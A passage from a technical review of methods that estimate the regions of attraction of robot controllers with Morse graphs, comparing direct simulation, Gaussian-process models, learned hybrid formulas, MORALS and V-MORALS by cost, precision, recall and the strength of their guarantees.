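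If each step takes 1 millisecond, the computation takes under two hours for the pendulum and about six days for the learned car. The pendulum's grid has 65,536 cells, and the grids for the other two systems have about a million each. With a million cells, each of the acrobot's four variables is divided into only 32 intervals on average. Dividing 12 variables as finely would produce about 10¹⁸ cells.

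For the car with LQR, the grid was too coarse, and the method found a single attractor candidate that covered 74 per cent of the state space. This result is not false, but it is useless because it does not identify any of the true region. The comparison methods assumed that the goal was an attractor, so they wrongly included starts from which the car does not settle there. Some runs that begin close to the goal leave the state space because the car can't back up.

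The researchers added a node to the graph for runs that leave the state space. They used it for the car with the Corke controller and excluded cells from which a run might leave.

The graphs also show behaviours that a success rate does not capture. The pendulum with LQR has three attractor candidates, only one of which contains the upright goal. For the car with a learned policy, the attractor on a coarse grid is a ring, because a car that arrives with the wrong heading drives a loop to correct it. A finer grid distinguishes these loops from endless circling and leaves a smaller attractor around the goal.

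### Predicting most of the short runs

A statistical model can replace most of the simulations. *Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) fits a Gaussian process to a few hundred or a few thousand short runs. The fitted model predicts where a short run from any starting state will end, with a standard deviation that is larger where data is sparse.

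For each cell, the program draws a box around the predicted endpoints of the cell's corners. It draws a second box that should contain the true endpoint of the cell's centre at a chosen confidence level, such as 95 per cent. It then draws an arrow from the cell to every cell that either box touches. The analyst can then simulate more runs where the model's predictions are uncertain and refit the model.

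| System and controller | Morse graph with direct simulation | With a Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 97%, 6.6 million steps | 91%, 120,000 steps |
| Mountain car, learned | 100%, 6.6 million | 100%, 3,000 |
| Lunar lander, hand-designed | 100%, 1 million | 79%, 300,000 |
| Car, learned | 100%, 520 million | 100%, 10,000 |
| Acrobot, LQR | 96%, 1.1 billion | 100%, 100,000 |
| Acrobot, hybrid | 99%, 2.1 billion | 100%, 2.5 million |

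The reduction ranges from a factor of three for the lander to 52,000 for the learned car. But the computed region of attraction can now include starting states that don't belong to it. For the pendulum, the first 300 runs supported a confidence level of only 12.5 per cent, and the program wrongly added 2 per cent of the state space to the region. After 900 more runs in and around the region, the confidence level was 95 per cent and these errors had disappeared. For the lander, the program wrongly included between 1 and 22 per cent of the state space, and more data did not fix the model. The lander violates the method's assumptions because its goal is a line of states, not an attractor.

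The 95 per cent confidence applies to the centre of each cell separately, and only if the real dynamics behave like a random draw from the Gaussian process. On a grid of 65,536 cells, as many as 3,300 centres could on average fall outside their boxes, so the confidence that the whole graph is right may be far below 95 per cent.

*Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems* (Rivas, Kalies and colleagues, 2025) compared both versions with a third, which learns a separate formula for each region of the state space. It counted the recurrent sets each method found on a 128 by 128 grid for two systems, each with two state variables.

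| System | True equations | Lipschitz balls | Gaussian process | Learned formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene switch with abrupt changes | 9 | 9 | 19 | 9 |
| Oscillator | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Gaussian process assumes smooth dynamics, so it produced spurious recurrent sets near the gene switch's abrupt changes. Policies that jump between discrete actions may cause the same problem. On the oscillator, the Lipschitz version merged everything into one set because using a single Lipschitz constant L for the whole state space made the balls too large near the centre.

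The learned formulas did best, but both systems had the form that this method assumes, and the method was also given the rate of change at each recorded state, which the Gaussian process was not. Rivas and colleagues prove that enlarging every box by the learned model's greatest error makes their graph valid for the true system. The analyst needs to know a bound on that error, which the recorded runs alone do not provide.

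### Two coordinates for a humanoid robot

A humanoid robot has so many state variables that a grid over all of them is impractical. *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) instead trains an encoder network to compress each state to two numbers. A second network predicts how these numbers change, and a third reconstructs the full state from them, which trains the encoder to keep the relevant information. The program then builds a Morse graph on a grid over the two numbers, using only cells near encoded states, and simplifies the graph to three outcomes: success, failure and undecided.

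In the table, precision is the share of starts the method placed in the success region that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful starts it placed there. The data for the three-fingered hand, which pushes a cube, come from a real robot.

| System and controller | State variables | Training runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 4 | 1,024 | 94% | 85% |
| Cart with a pole, LQR | 5 | 1,440 | 86% | 77% |
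| Humanoid standing up, learned | 67 | 1,000 | 91% | 91% |
| Three-fingered hand, learned | 96 | 3,072 | 90% | 97% |

The results for the two simple systems are informative because only 15 to 35 per cent of their starts succeed. The learned controllers succeed from 80 to 90 per cent of starts, so a method that always predicted success would also score well on them. When Vieira and colleagues gave the encoder three numbers for the humanoid instead of two, the success region grew to cover every valid cell. The method was then always predicting success, yet its precision was 89 per cent and its recall 100 per cent.

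About 89 per cent of the test starts must therefore have succeeded. Out of 1,000 such starts, 110 would fail, and the version with two numbers would place roughly 80 of those, nearly three-quarters, in the success region, even though its precision and recall are both 91 per cent. On a harder task for the hand, lifting the cube, precision fell to 65 per cent and recall was 100 per cent.

The number of attractors is not an independent finding either, because Vieira and colleagues expected both success and failure and restarted every trial in which the program found fewer than two attractors. An analyst who doesn't know how many outcomes there are could not use this rule to count them.

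### What the compression costs in guarantees

The Morse graph in MORALS is a valid map of the learned two-number system if L is a correct bound for that system. It may not be valid for the robot, because two states with different outcomes can be compressed to almost the same pair of numbers, and the network that predicts the motion has no proved bound on its error. Raising L does not fix either problem. For the humanoid, doubling L raised precision by only one percentage point and cut recall from 91 to 56 per cent. Vieira and colleagues state that MORALS does not give a conservative estimate of the region of attraction.

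*Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* by Gameiro, Gelb and Mischaikow (2025) shows why even a very accurate learned model can be wrong about long-run behaviour. In their example, a function is 0 up to x = 0.5, rises as 2x − 1, and then levels off at 1. It has two resting points, 0 and 1. A learned function that levels off at 0.999 has only one resting point, while levelling off at 1.001 gives three. No finite amount of data can rule out such a small error.

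The graph of cells can still be right, because the cell around 1 has an arrow to itself in all three cases. Gameiro, Gelb and Mischaikow prove that a network close enough to the true dynamics recovers the order between the main recurrent sets, though it may split one of them into several. They give no figure for how close the network must be, and see no way to derive one from finite data without further assumptions. Their theorem also requires continuous dynamics and a network that works on the full state, so it does not cover the compression to two numbers.

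The machine-learning method of Gameiro, Gelb and colleagues also keeps the full state but uses far fewer cells than a regular grid. They simulate long runs from many starting states, group the final states into attractors, and train a network to predict which attractor a starting state leads to. They derive the cells from the regions into which the network divides the state space. Unlike a full grid, the method can miss an attractor that no sampled run reaches. Their networks also could not follow complicated borders.

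*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to robots for which only video is available. Its encoder compresses a short sequence of images into a few numbers, because a single image does not show speed, and is trained to separate successful runs from failed ones. For the humanoid, recall was 38 per cent when the encoder used two numbers and 73 per cent when it used three, with 100 per cent precision in the latter case.

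Aladin and colleagues rank the image version below the original method, which has a higher combined score for precision and recall with three numbers. But the image version is more useful for finding failures, because it placed no failed start in the success region, while the original placed every start there. The image version is sensitive to noise, and its combined score fell from 0.84 on images with the background removed to 0.30 when it was trained and tested on noisy images.
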